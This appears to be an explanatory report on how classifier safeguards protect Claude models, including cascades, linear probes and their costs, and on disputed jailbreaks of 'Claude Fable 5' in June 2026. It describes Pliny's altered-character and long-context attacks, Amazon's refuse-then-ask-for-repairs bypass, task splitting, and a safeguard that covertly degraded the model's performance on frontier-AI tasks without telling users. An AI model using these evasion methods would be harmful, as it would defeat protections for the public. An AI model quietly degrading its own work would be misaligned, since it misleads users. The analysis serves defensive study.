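The rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. If the two designs were equally robust, a difference at least this large in the new one's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The two systems also protected different models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

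The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair because a larger model now had to read the answers. It also lost the old output classifier's protection against long prompts that dilute harmful content, since it has to find the harmful part in a conversation of any length. A company could keep an output classifier as an additional layer, but Cunningham and colleagues tested the exchange classifier without one.

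### The arithmetic of a cascade

In a cascade, only the cheap first check reads everything. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 forerunner of the redesign, give the average cost as

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the two checks and $f$ is the share of harmless traffic that the first check passes on. (Harmful traffic is too rare to affect the cost much.) If the first check costs 2 units and passes on 5% of traffic to a second that costs 50, the average is $2 + 0.05 \times 50 = 4.5$ units. Running the second check on everything would cost more than ten times as much.

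The saving reduces detection, because the system blocks a harmful request only if both checks flag it. If they catch 98% and 95% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, together they catch $0.98 \times 0.95$, or about 93%. If either check could block a request on its own, they would catch $1 - 0.02 \times 0.05$, or 99.9%.

False positives go the other way. The table assumes that the second check wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, again independently of the first.

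| | Cascade | Two layers that can each block |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost in units | 4.5 | 52 |
| Harmful requests caught | 93.1% | 99.9% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.05% | 5.95% |

The first check in a cascade can flag a fair number of harmless requests, because a flag only sends the request to a second check. If the first check could block requests on its own, it would block nearly 6% of harmless ones. The company would then have to raise the threshold, and the check would no longer catch 98% of harmful requests.

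Errors that the two checks share also raise the cascade's catch rate and lower that of the separate layers. If the second check misses everything the first one misses, the cascade catches 95% instead of 93%, while the separate layers catch 98% instead of 99.9%.

These figures may not hold if attackers target the first check. A request that gets past it never reaches the second, however good the second is. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues raised this problem even though some of their cascades did slightly better than the strong classifier alone. They think the weak first check removed some of the strong classifier's false positives, but caution that this gain, measured on a fixed set of examples, may disappear once attackers look for ways past the first check.

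In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first check passed roughly 10% of traffic to a second check based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and used about a third as much compute as the second. The system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. More than half of that improvement came from an updated classifier and more efficient software, which cut the second check's own compute to a third. If the first check uses 1 unit of compute, the average is $1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.3$ units. The first check accounts for 77% of that, which matches the paper's figure, so any further saving would have to come mainly from the first check.

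### What a linear probe reads

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight it has learned and adds up the results:

$$z_t = \sum_i w_i\,a_{t,i} + b$$

Here $a_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th activation at token $t$, and $b$ is a constant. The probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, or some 20,000 times as many.

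Like the 2025 output classifier, the probe has to learn token-by-token scores from a single label per example. Suppose two conversations open in the same way and only one of them becomes harmful. Ordinary training pushes the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, even though the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the raw scores over a short run of tokens, which gives a smoothed score $\bar z_t$, and then giving each position a weight in training proportional to

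$$e^{\bar z_t}$$

A position with a smoothed score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. Training barely penalizes the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful conversation, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless one. In the team's tests, this method worked better than the one used to train the 2025 output classifier.

The team then tried the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose attacks were not in the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the cascade's small first classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5, though it flagged harmless science questions more often. Probes on fewer layers of the model let more attacks through.

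Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two text classifiers, probably because the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than the two text classifiers' did with each other. OpenAI's checks on prompts and answers mostly missed the same cases, so they seemed to lack this independence.

Google DeepMind's results on cyberattack requests also suggest that the two kinds of classifier have different weaknesses. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4% of requests containing publicly known jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. When another model had rewritten the requests to hide their purpose, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

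### Meaning, trigger words and altered characters

A probe reads the protected model's internal activity, so it can use that model's interpretation of a message, whereas a text classifier has to form its own. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the probe's signal to "gut intuitions" and argues that attackers will find a model's internal activity much harder to manipulate than its final answer.

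Other research gives reasons to doubt that probes mainly detect meaning. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests had largely learned typical phrasing and trigger words. In tests that controlled for these patterns, probe accuracy on one small Gemma model fell from about 99% to between 8% and 37%.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a more mixed result. Tsatsos used harmful and harmless questions that share the same alarming words, such as questions about killing a person and killing a computer process. The probes ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 15 to 20 percentage points more often than a classifier that had only the text. On a second set of requests, the advantage was 3 to 20 points, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. Tsatsos trained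 the probes on only 450 questions, so a company with much more data can probably do better.

More training data doesn't seem to eliminate false positives, however. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, which shares two authors with the Anthropic paper, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) note that these errors persisted even though Anthropic's training data contained many harmless technical conversations. They blame training methods that let a few high-scoring tokens determine the classification. Their method requires support from several stretches of text. It caught about 36% more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, when both methods flagged 1% of harmless ones. It still did worse in long expert conversations full of technical vocabulary.

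If Claude recognises a word despite altered characters, such as a foreign letter, its activations should reflect that, so a probe should help even if a small separate classifier gets nothing useful from the odd tokens. This is an inference, because Cunningham and colleagues don't report results for altered characters separately.

In the closest direct test, He and colleagues encoded text in several ways that replace or rearrange letters, then ran a probe on a small Llama model that couldn't read the encodings. The probe ranked harmful text above harmless text about 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. After they trained the model to read the encodings, the same probe scored as high as 98.85%, close to its 99.9% on plain text.

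So the probe's performance roughly tracked how well the model could read the disguised text. That is reassuring for the worst case, in which the model understands the disguise completely. Text that the model can't read at all is of little use to an attacker. The study provides less evidence about partial understanding, where a model might understand enough to answer but produce activations unlike those the probe learned to recognize. It also didn't test attackers who knew about the probe and adapted to it.

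There is less reason for confidence about very long conversations. Cunningham and colleagues cut off their test exchanges at 20,000 tokens, a small fraction of what current models can process. Their probe is triggered by a high score over a short stretch, so harmless text elsewhere shouldn't dilute the signal much, but each additional stretch adds another chance of a false positive. Kramár and colleagues saw this when they tested the moving-average probe from Anthropic's 2025 work. On prompts padded with program code, it missed only 1.7% of attacks but flagged 13.6% of the harmless prompts.

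### The four systems compared

The final, "production-grade" system uses a probe as the first check. The probe scores every exchange as Claude writes, and if the score is high enough, an exchange classifier based on Haiku 4.5 scores it too. The system then combines the two raw scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, if the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.8, which is 0.31 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.73 for the probe alone. A high probe score can also outweigh a low classifier score, which a simple cascade doesn't allow. Exchanges that the probe fails to pass on still never reach the classifier.

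Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial that records verdicts without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage. Because the probe itself uses almost no compute, the average compute is $0.055 \times 3 = 0.165$ in the units used for the earlier cascade, about an eighth of that cascade's 1.3. The paper reports the same reduction.

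| System | Computing cost, with the old design as 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
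| Production-grade system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in computing needed. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, whereas the 2025 classifiers added 23.7% for the model they protected.

The final system refused 0.05% of production traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% the old design refused when Anthropic ran it for this comparison. Anthropic reports a larger drop, 87%, because it measures from the 0.38% in its 2025 research. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Even at 0.05%, the chance of a refusal accumulates over a long conversation.

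The vulnerability rates are per thousand attempts, and most attempts are small steps in developing an attack, so the rates don't measure the chance that a finished jailbreak will work. The last row has only one vulnerability, so the ranking of the three newer systems means little. The production-grade system's lead over the old design would be at least this large by chance about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The redesign therefore probably made the system more robust, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

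Cunningham and colleagues estimate from usage logs that testers spent 1,736 hours on the final system. The testers found its one high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours, and none of them got answers to all eight questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The rounds of testing weren't identical. Testers of the last two systems could earn up to $35,000 and had some help that earlier testers lacked, including sample questions with their grading criteria. Anthropic had also replaced four of the eight questions.

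The most serious finding, given in a footnote, is that experts working outside the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade without a probe, using substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody in the programme had found one in 569,000 attempts. The paper reports no universal jailbreak for the production-grade system, but doesn't say whether those experts attacked it with the same effort. Because the programme missed the jailbreak in the earlier cascade, its failure to find one in the production-grade system, after about a third as many attempts, is fairly weak evidence that none exists.

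Google DeepMind's work also led to probes in the public versions of Gemini. Anthropic extended its own design to cyberattacks in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with a probe and a classifier that jointly decide whether to block a possible attack. According to Anthropic, the training data for these classifiers included attacks from automated red-teaming and gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out over many steps, because such tasks would make large-scale abuse possible.

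## Claude Fable 5: tests before launch and the disputed jailbreak of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The next day, a well-known jailbreaker announced that he had got past its safeguards, using methods that included altered characters and long contexts. Anthropic denied the claim. Much of the disagreement was about which layer of the system he had beaten.

### The safeguards at launch

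The first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to a limited group of security specialists and software providers. A public release needed stronger safeguards, and in the month before the launch Anthropic doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams.

Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 lists three areas in which a classifier hands requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The first is cybersecurity, including much work that defenders do as well as attackers. The second is biology and chemistry, where most requests are handed over. Earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough. The third is distillation, collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing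 model.

The system card adds a fourth area, the development of frontier AI models. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers whose models might have weaker safeguards. Unlike the others, the safeguard for this area at first reduced the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users, according to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the Norwegian research centre Simula. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on 10 June that the company had reversed course after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". The next day Anthropic changed the system card to describe an ordinary handover to an Opus model.

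After a block, Anthropic's own apps automatically switch to another model and show the user a notice. Developers who connect their software directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to answer instead. If they have arranged this on Anthropic's servers, the response records the switch. A screenshot of an answer to someone using Fable 5 may therefore show text written by Opus 4.8.

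The early figure, that fewer than 5% of sessions had a handover, is an average over all users, most of whom presumably never asked about hacking or viruses. A biologist would have seen handovers far more often, because the company was deliberately handing over most biology questions. It chose broad classifiers so that it could launch sooner, and planned to make them more precise afterwards.

The 30-day retention policy also covered business customers, including those who used the model through another company's cloud service. Anthropic promised not to train models on this data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The retained traffic also gave the company a record to search when somebody claimed a jailbreak.

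The cybersecurity safeguards nearly always triggered when nobody was trying to evade them. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, a set of tasks about exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, after 27 turns on average. The classifiers probably couldn't detect the purpose of the work until some of it had been done. The model may have made some progress by then, but Anthropic doesn't report how much.

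### Eight tests of the cybersecurity safeguards

Before the launch, Anthropic and several outside groups attacked the cybersecurity safeguards. For most of these tests, Anthropic wrote realistic tasks, such as developing ransomware or exploiting a known flaw. It chose tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of ability. Attackers could use their own software and teams of AI agents as well as prompts.

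Many of the tests used a stand-in for Fable 5, a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 with its final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, and sometimes several steps of a longer task |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 stand-in | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks |
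| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Mainly the stand-in | At least ten days | One exploit of a Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Not specified | About 20 hours | No success with ransomware |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 stand-in | Not given | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
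| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 with its final safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No compliance with harmful single requests |

The launch post cites over 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing in which no one found a universal jailbreak. According to the system card, those hours went into the public contest, where people attacked the stand-in. The stand-in had the same classifier as Fable 5, but Anthropic had trained its probe on Opus 4.8 and acknowledges that the two systems are therefore not identical.

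Fable 5 itself received only the 2,000 private submissions. At the public contest's success rate, the expected number of jailbreaks among them would be

$$2{,}000 \times \frac{2}{100{,}000} = 0.04$$

Even if Fable 5 had been ten times easier to jailbreak than the stand-in, the expected number of successes would have been 0.4, and the chance of none would still have been about 67% ($e^{-0.4}$). The private contest's lack of successes is therefore weak evidence on its own. This calculation assumes that the two groups of participants were equally skilled, but the private group, which Anthropic had vetted, may have been more skilled.

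Participants in both contests had no direct programming access to the model, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

Anthropic's own automated test had neither restriction. A version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training tried to get the tested model to complete short hacking tasks, and it could go back or start again whenever the classifiers stopped it. The attacker succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, each with its normal safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5. The tasks were mostly simple, and some involved little more than encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

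This test doesn't measure the effect of conversation length, even though it allowed up to 400 turns. The attacker could also split a task into small parts and rewind at will, and Anthropic published no breakdown by number of turns. In September 2026 Anthropic repeated the test with a revised set of tasks and eight runs per model. Fable 5.1, the next version, was about as robust as Fable 5.

AISI's test is the most informative because its testers were independent and attacked the version that Anthropic was about to release. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes keep the jailbreak working through several steps of a task that the model was carrying out with tools. They could not yet get the model to complete long tasks reliably, and were still trying when Fable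 5 came out. Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. By the release, the classifiers had done so for complete attacks but not for single questions.

AISI warned against comparing these times with its results for other systems. It had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks, which it hadn't tested this way before.

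The partner's result of zero with 30 public jailbreaks doesn't contradict AISI's. A company can train its classifiers on techniques that are already public, while AISI's testers developed an attack for this system. The partner's test used single requests, so it provides no evidence about long conversations. Anthropic doesn't list the 30 jailbreaks, so readers can't tell whether any used altered characters.

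*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from outside the company, found that fixed ways of disguising text, such as encodings and ciphers, worked in only 0.04% of attempts on Fable 5, but attacks that adapted to the model's refusals sometimes succeeded.

The most useful observation about long exchanges came from 10a Labs, whose testers found that the classifiers reacted to more than risky keywords and detected the overall pattern of an attack once enough of its pieces had appeared together. In such cases a longer conversation helps the classifier, because evidence accumulates. The delay before the safeguards triggered on ExploitBench is consistent with this. Attacks that build up over a conversation differ from the padded texts in which general-purpose guardrails missed so much. None of the tests before launch measured dilution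 separately.

### Pliny's claim and Anthropic's reply

The pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator wrote on X on 10 June that he had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes his evidence as screenshots and a text he presented as the model's system prompt. He claimed to have used several AI agents to obtain useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* lists altered characters and long-context framing among the methods he reported.

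The system prompt matters least. Anthropic has not confirmed that the text is genuine, but even a genuine copy would not show that a classifier had failed, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing them.

An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the posts did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. The company first argued that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, and called this a well-known weakness of nearly all large language models. It said its strongest protections are separate classifiers, which keep running whether or not the model refuses. That description is correct and explains why persuading the model isn't enough, but it doesn't establish that the classifiers caught what they should have in Pliny's conversations.

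Anthropic also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5. There are two possible innocent explanations. If several AI agents were working together, another agent may have written the outputs. Or a classifier may have triggered and Opus 4.8 may have answered instead, which would mean the safeguard worked. SecurityWeek didn't identify the outputs or the models that wrote them, so outsiders can't tell whether either explanation applies.

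According to Anthropic, the outputs that did come from Fable 5 contained only general information from public sources and gave no meaningful help with causing harm. That is a reasonable test, since the safeguards exist to prevent such help. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the information being public doesn't fully settle whether the outputs helped, because a model can save an attacker a lot of work by selecting and organising public information.

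A harmless answer can still reveal a gap in the classifiers. At launch, Anthropic was routing most chemistry requests away from Fable 5, whether or not they were dangerous. If one of Pliny's chemistry answers did come from Fable 5, a classifier had probably let through a request it was supposed to reroute. This would be a minor jailbreak by Anthropic's later definition.

On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that it considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far to be of this minor kind. It didn't say whether this included Pliny's examples. If it did, Anthropic's position had softened since its reply to SecurityWeek, where it reserved the word "jailbreak" for methods that defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. In its launch post, Anthropic had used the word more broadly, to include minor jailbreaks that work only in very limited contexts. Pliny may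 well have had a jailbreak in that broader sense, and Anthropic may still have been right that he had not unlocked anything dangerous.

Anthropic said that a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. Only Anthropic has the logs, so its review is the best evidence of how widespread successful attacks were. Its value depends on how Anthropic searched, because a disguise that fooled the classifiers could also have fooled a review that relied on similar automated tools. Checking the conversations behind Pliny's screenshots would avoid that problem, if the company could identify them.

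Some commentators accepted the claim as fact, including Schneier on Security, whose *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) said that somebody had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. Anthropic did withdraw the model on 12 June, but after a different report. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 0DIN, which sells jailbreak testing, found 130 known jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, but doesn't say which safeguards they got past.

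### Overcoming a refusal and defeating a classifier

The main model writes the refusals, and it can change its response when the user rephrases a question or argues with it. The classifiers don't take part in the conversation, and persuading the model doesn't change their instructions or thresholds. To get a dangerous answer, an attacker has to persuade the model and also keep the classifiers' scores low, both for the request and for the answer as the model writes it.

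A screenshot of an answer about a sensitive subject doesn't show which of these things happened. It fits at least four different events.

| What happened | Did Fable 5's classifiers fail? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered a question on a subject that the classifiers don't cover | No | The question |
| A classifier triggered and Opus 4.8 answered | No | A record of which model answered |
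| Fable 5 gave a harmless answer to a request that it should have handed over | Yes, in a minor way | The same record, and an expert's assessment of the answer |
| Fable 5 gave real help with something dangerous | Yes, seriously | The same record, and a comparison with what other tools provide |

Psychological manipulation is a likely example of the first row, because it isn't among the subjects that Anthropic lists for Fable 5's new classifiers. On such subjects, the model's own refusals are the main safeguard against a harmful answer, so overcoming them is a real failure even though every classifier is working as designed.

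The refusals also matter on subjects that the classifiers do cover. In the earlier example, ten of a hundred harmful requests got past the input classifier, and one got a harmful answer. If an attacker can overcome every refusal, the model answers all ten, and the output classifier stops five of those answers. The number of harmful answers rises from one to five, although neither classifier has become worse.

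Altered characters and long contexts can each weaken a model's refusals as well as classifiers. So if either method helped Pliny, it could have worked entirely by weakening refusals, as Anthropic's account implies.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most direct evidence would be complete records of Pliny's conversations, showing which model wrote each answer and how the classifiers scored each step. Anthropic presumably had these records for at least 30 days, though it would have needed to match them to the screenshots. It has published none of them, and doing so would reveal the jailbreak and give the next attacker useful information about the scores. But it could have shown them to AISI or CAISI and let either body publish a verdict.

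Even complete records wouldn't show how reliable the method was. A screenshot shows one success out of an unknown number of attempts. If a method works 1% of the time, someone who tries it 200 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one success to post ($1 - 0.99^{200}$). To measure reliability, testers would have to repeat the method many times on the system as it stood on 10 June. Outsiders can no longer do this, because Anthropic added a new cybersecurity classifier before it restored access on 1 July.

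Pliny reported several methods together, and no public test separates their effects, so the June episode provides no measure of how much, if at all, altered characters or long contexts contributed. To measure this, a tester would have to send the same requests with and without the altered characters, and separately with and without the long context, keeping everything else the same. The tester would also have to record refusals and classifier blocks separately, because a higher success rate might reflect only weaker refusals.

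Independent experts could judge how dangerous the answers were by comparing them with answers from the less restricted Mythos 5, and with what a search engine or an older model provides. If the disputed answers were much vaguer than those of Mythos 5, that would support Anthropic, whereas answers about as good as Mythos 5's and better than anything available elsewhere would support Pliny.

No independent group has published such an examination of Pliny's examples. The closest evidence is AISI's test before the launch, in which skilled testers got answers to single cybersecurity questions within hours. That makes a partial success on the first day plausible, but it doesn't verify any of Pliny's outputs, and AISI didn't say whether its testers used methods similar to his.

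CAISI has also tested the safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the original and the updated versions were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic gives no figures, and the assessment concerns the safeguards in general. FAR.AI tested widely accessible jailbreaks on questions about weapons and cyberattacks (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It did not break Fable 5 cheaply, which is evidence against a cheap universal jailbreak, but Pliny's screenshots could be genuine even if no such jailbreak exists.

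Independent tests of Fable 5 are hard to run. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports that when the developers of a cybersecurity model tried to include Fable 5 in a comparison based on 500 harmful tasks, Anthropic's systems quickly suspended their account, and they had to leave Fable 5's result blank. The suspension suggests that account checks work against someone who openly sends one harmful request after another. But the checks also block honest researchers who don't have special access.

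Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's own figures either. Simula found that several of the strongest benchmark results in the system card depend on internal test software, very large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. The automated 400-turn test is similarly hard to check, because the attacker was a version of Claude that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public.

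Such a disagreement is much easier to resolve when both sides have the transcripts, as they did in a later test of Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking the model and reported 11 possible jailbreaks. Anthropic reviewed the conversations and concluded that one contained only permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that Anthropic's rules also allow. Only four of these ten attempts led to a working exploit, each time with essential parts from a second, weaker model. People can still disagree about whether those four were jailbreaks, but the transcripts show which model did what.

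## The Amazon report, the withdrawal of Fable 5 and a scale for jailbreak severity

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. The order came two days after the public claim about altered characters and long contexts, but Anthropic and the news site Axios both trace the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, and no public description of that report mentions either method.

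### From Amazon's report to the order

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June to share a report on how its researchers had got past the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Claude models through its cloud service. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. The other companies' comments are not public, and Amazon told Axios that it doesn't share details of such discussions.

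On Friday, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat without giving details. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It barred all foreign nationals from the two models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone by about 10 p.m.

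*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes these organisations as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a retrained classifier.

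### Whether the report showed a jailbreak

The most detailed public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. Anthropic gave her the report privately and asked for her opinion, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new programs with planted flaws. They asked several Claude models to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They asked for repairs instead, and used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the repairs.

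Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass, but the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders. Anthropic's description is a little more concerning. The company confirms that the method led Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Both descriptions may refer to the same scripts, since defenders can test a patch by trying the attack to see whether it still works. An attacker can also use such a script as a starting point.

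Fable 5 declined to review the code, and the researchers then got much of the same information another way. This is hard to reconcile with Moussouris's claim that nobody bypassed anything. Whether it matters depends on how useful the information was.

Anthropic mainly argues that the method was of very little use. The company gave the same problems to weaker models, and many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. This is good evidence that Fable 5 gave no extra help with the flaws in the report, but weaker evidence about what the method could do with harder ones. Suppose a program contains one simple flaw and one that only Fable 5 could find. A request to repair the program might lead the model to both, but a comparison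 based on the simple flaw would show no difference between models. Anthropic states that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post describes no test on harder flaws.

The government's reasons are known mainly from unnamed officials. One told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they fell short of the bar set by Mythos. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so the safeguards are what keep Mythos's hacking abilities from the public. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if people can easily jailbreak those safeguards, the risk could be large enough that it would justify intervention if it came from another technology. An official worried about this would not be very reassured that weaker models could match the few examples in the report. A source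 familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

The scope of the order is harder to defend on these grounds. It covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, and it barred citizens of allied countries while in principle leaving Americans free to try the same method. Anthropic also objected that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, nearly all launches of leading models would stop, because every company's safeguards have such weaknesses. Some critics suspected another motive. CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner, who pointed to the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic and doubted that objective security concerns had driven the decision.

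Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris notes that her colleagues had not read the report, so by signing they gave their view of the policy but added no evidence about what Fable 5 did. The only public accounts of the technical facts come from Anthropic and an expert Anthropic chose.

### The safety margin around harmful requests

Amazon's researchers had found a way to get answers to requests in the safety margin, which Anthropic blocks on purpose even though they are probably harmless. In early July, Anthropic published a four-category list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block.

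| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can restrict access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
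| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws, installing patches | Allow, although some requests fall within the margin |

A request to repair a program looks benign, but the repair can involve finding flaws, which belongs in one of the two middle categories. The category depends on how hard the flaw is to find and what other models can do at the time. A classifier can't easily determine either from the conversation, which is a good practical reason to have a margin.

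The margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. In an invented example, a request for ransomware scores 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, a search for an ordinary bug scores 4, and a disguise lowers every score by 2. If the system blocks only scores above 8, the disguised ransomware request scores 7 and gets through. If it blocks everything above 3, that request is still blocked, and the disguise helps only with requests that originally scored between 3 and 5, such as the search for a bug. The drawback is that the system then also blocks every undisguised request between 3 and 8.

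A disguise that lowered scores by 7 would defeat both settings. The margin therefore protects much better against tricks that slightly confuse a classifier than against text the classifier can't interpret.

### The retrained classifier and CAISI's opinion

Before the model returned, Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that in the rest, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure applies to one known technique, and Anthropic doesn't say how many trials it ran or how much the wording varied between them.

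The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say by how much. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong that it couldn't be fixed, but right about the effect on defenders. In July, she was still complaining of "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way.

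Anthropic says CAISI has a high opinion of the old and new safeguards, but CAISI does not appear to have published a statement confirming this. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post doesn't claim that.

A statement from CAISI would be valuable because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the export controls. If Anthropic's account is right, the department restricted a model whose original safeguards its own specialists rated highly, although it isn't clear when they formed that view. Their view may have had little influence in June. An executive order signed the week before Fable 5's launch had divided the testing of new models among several security agencies, according to the Center for AI Safety, and had not given CAISI the central role.

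### How the severity scale works

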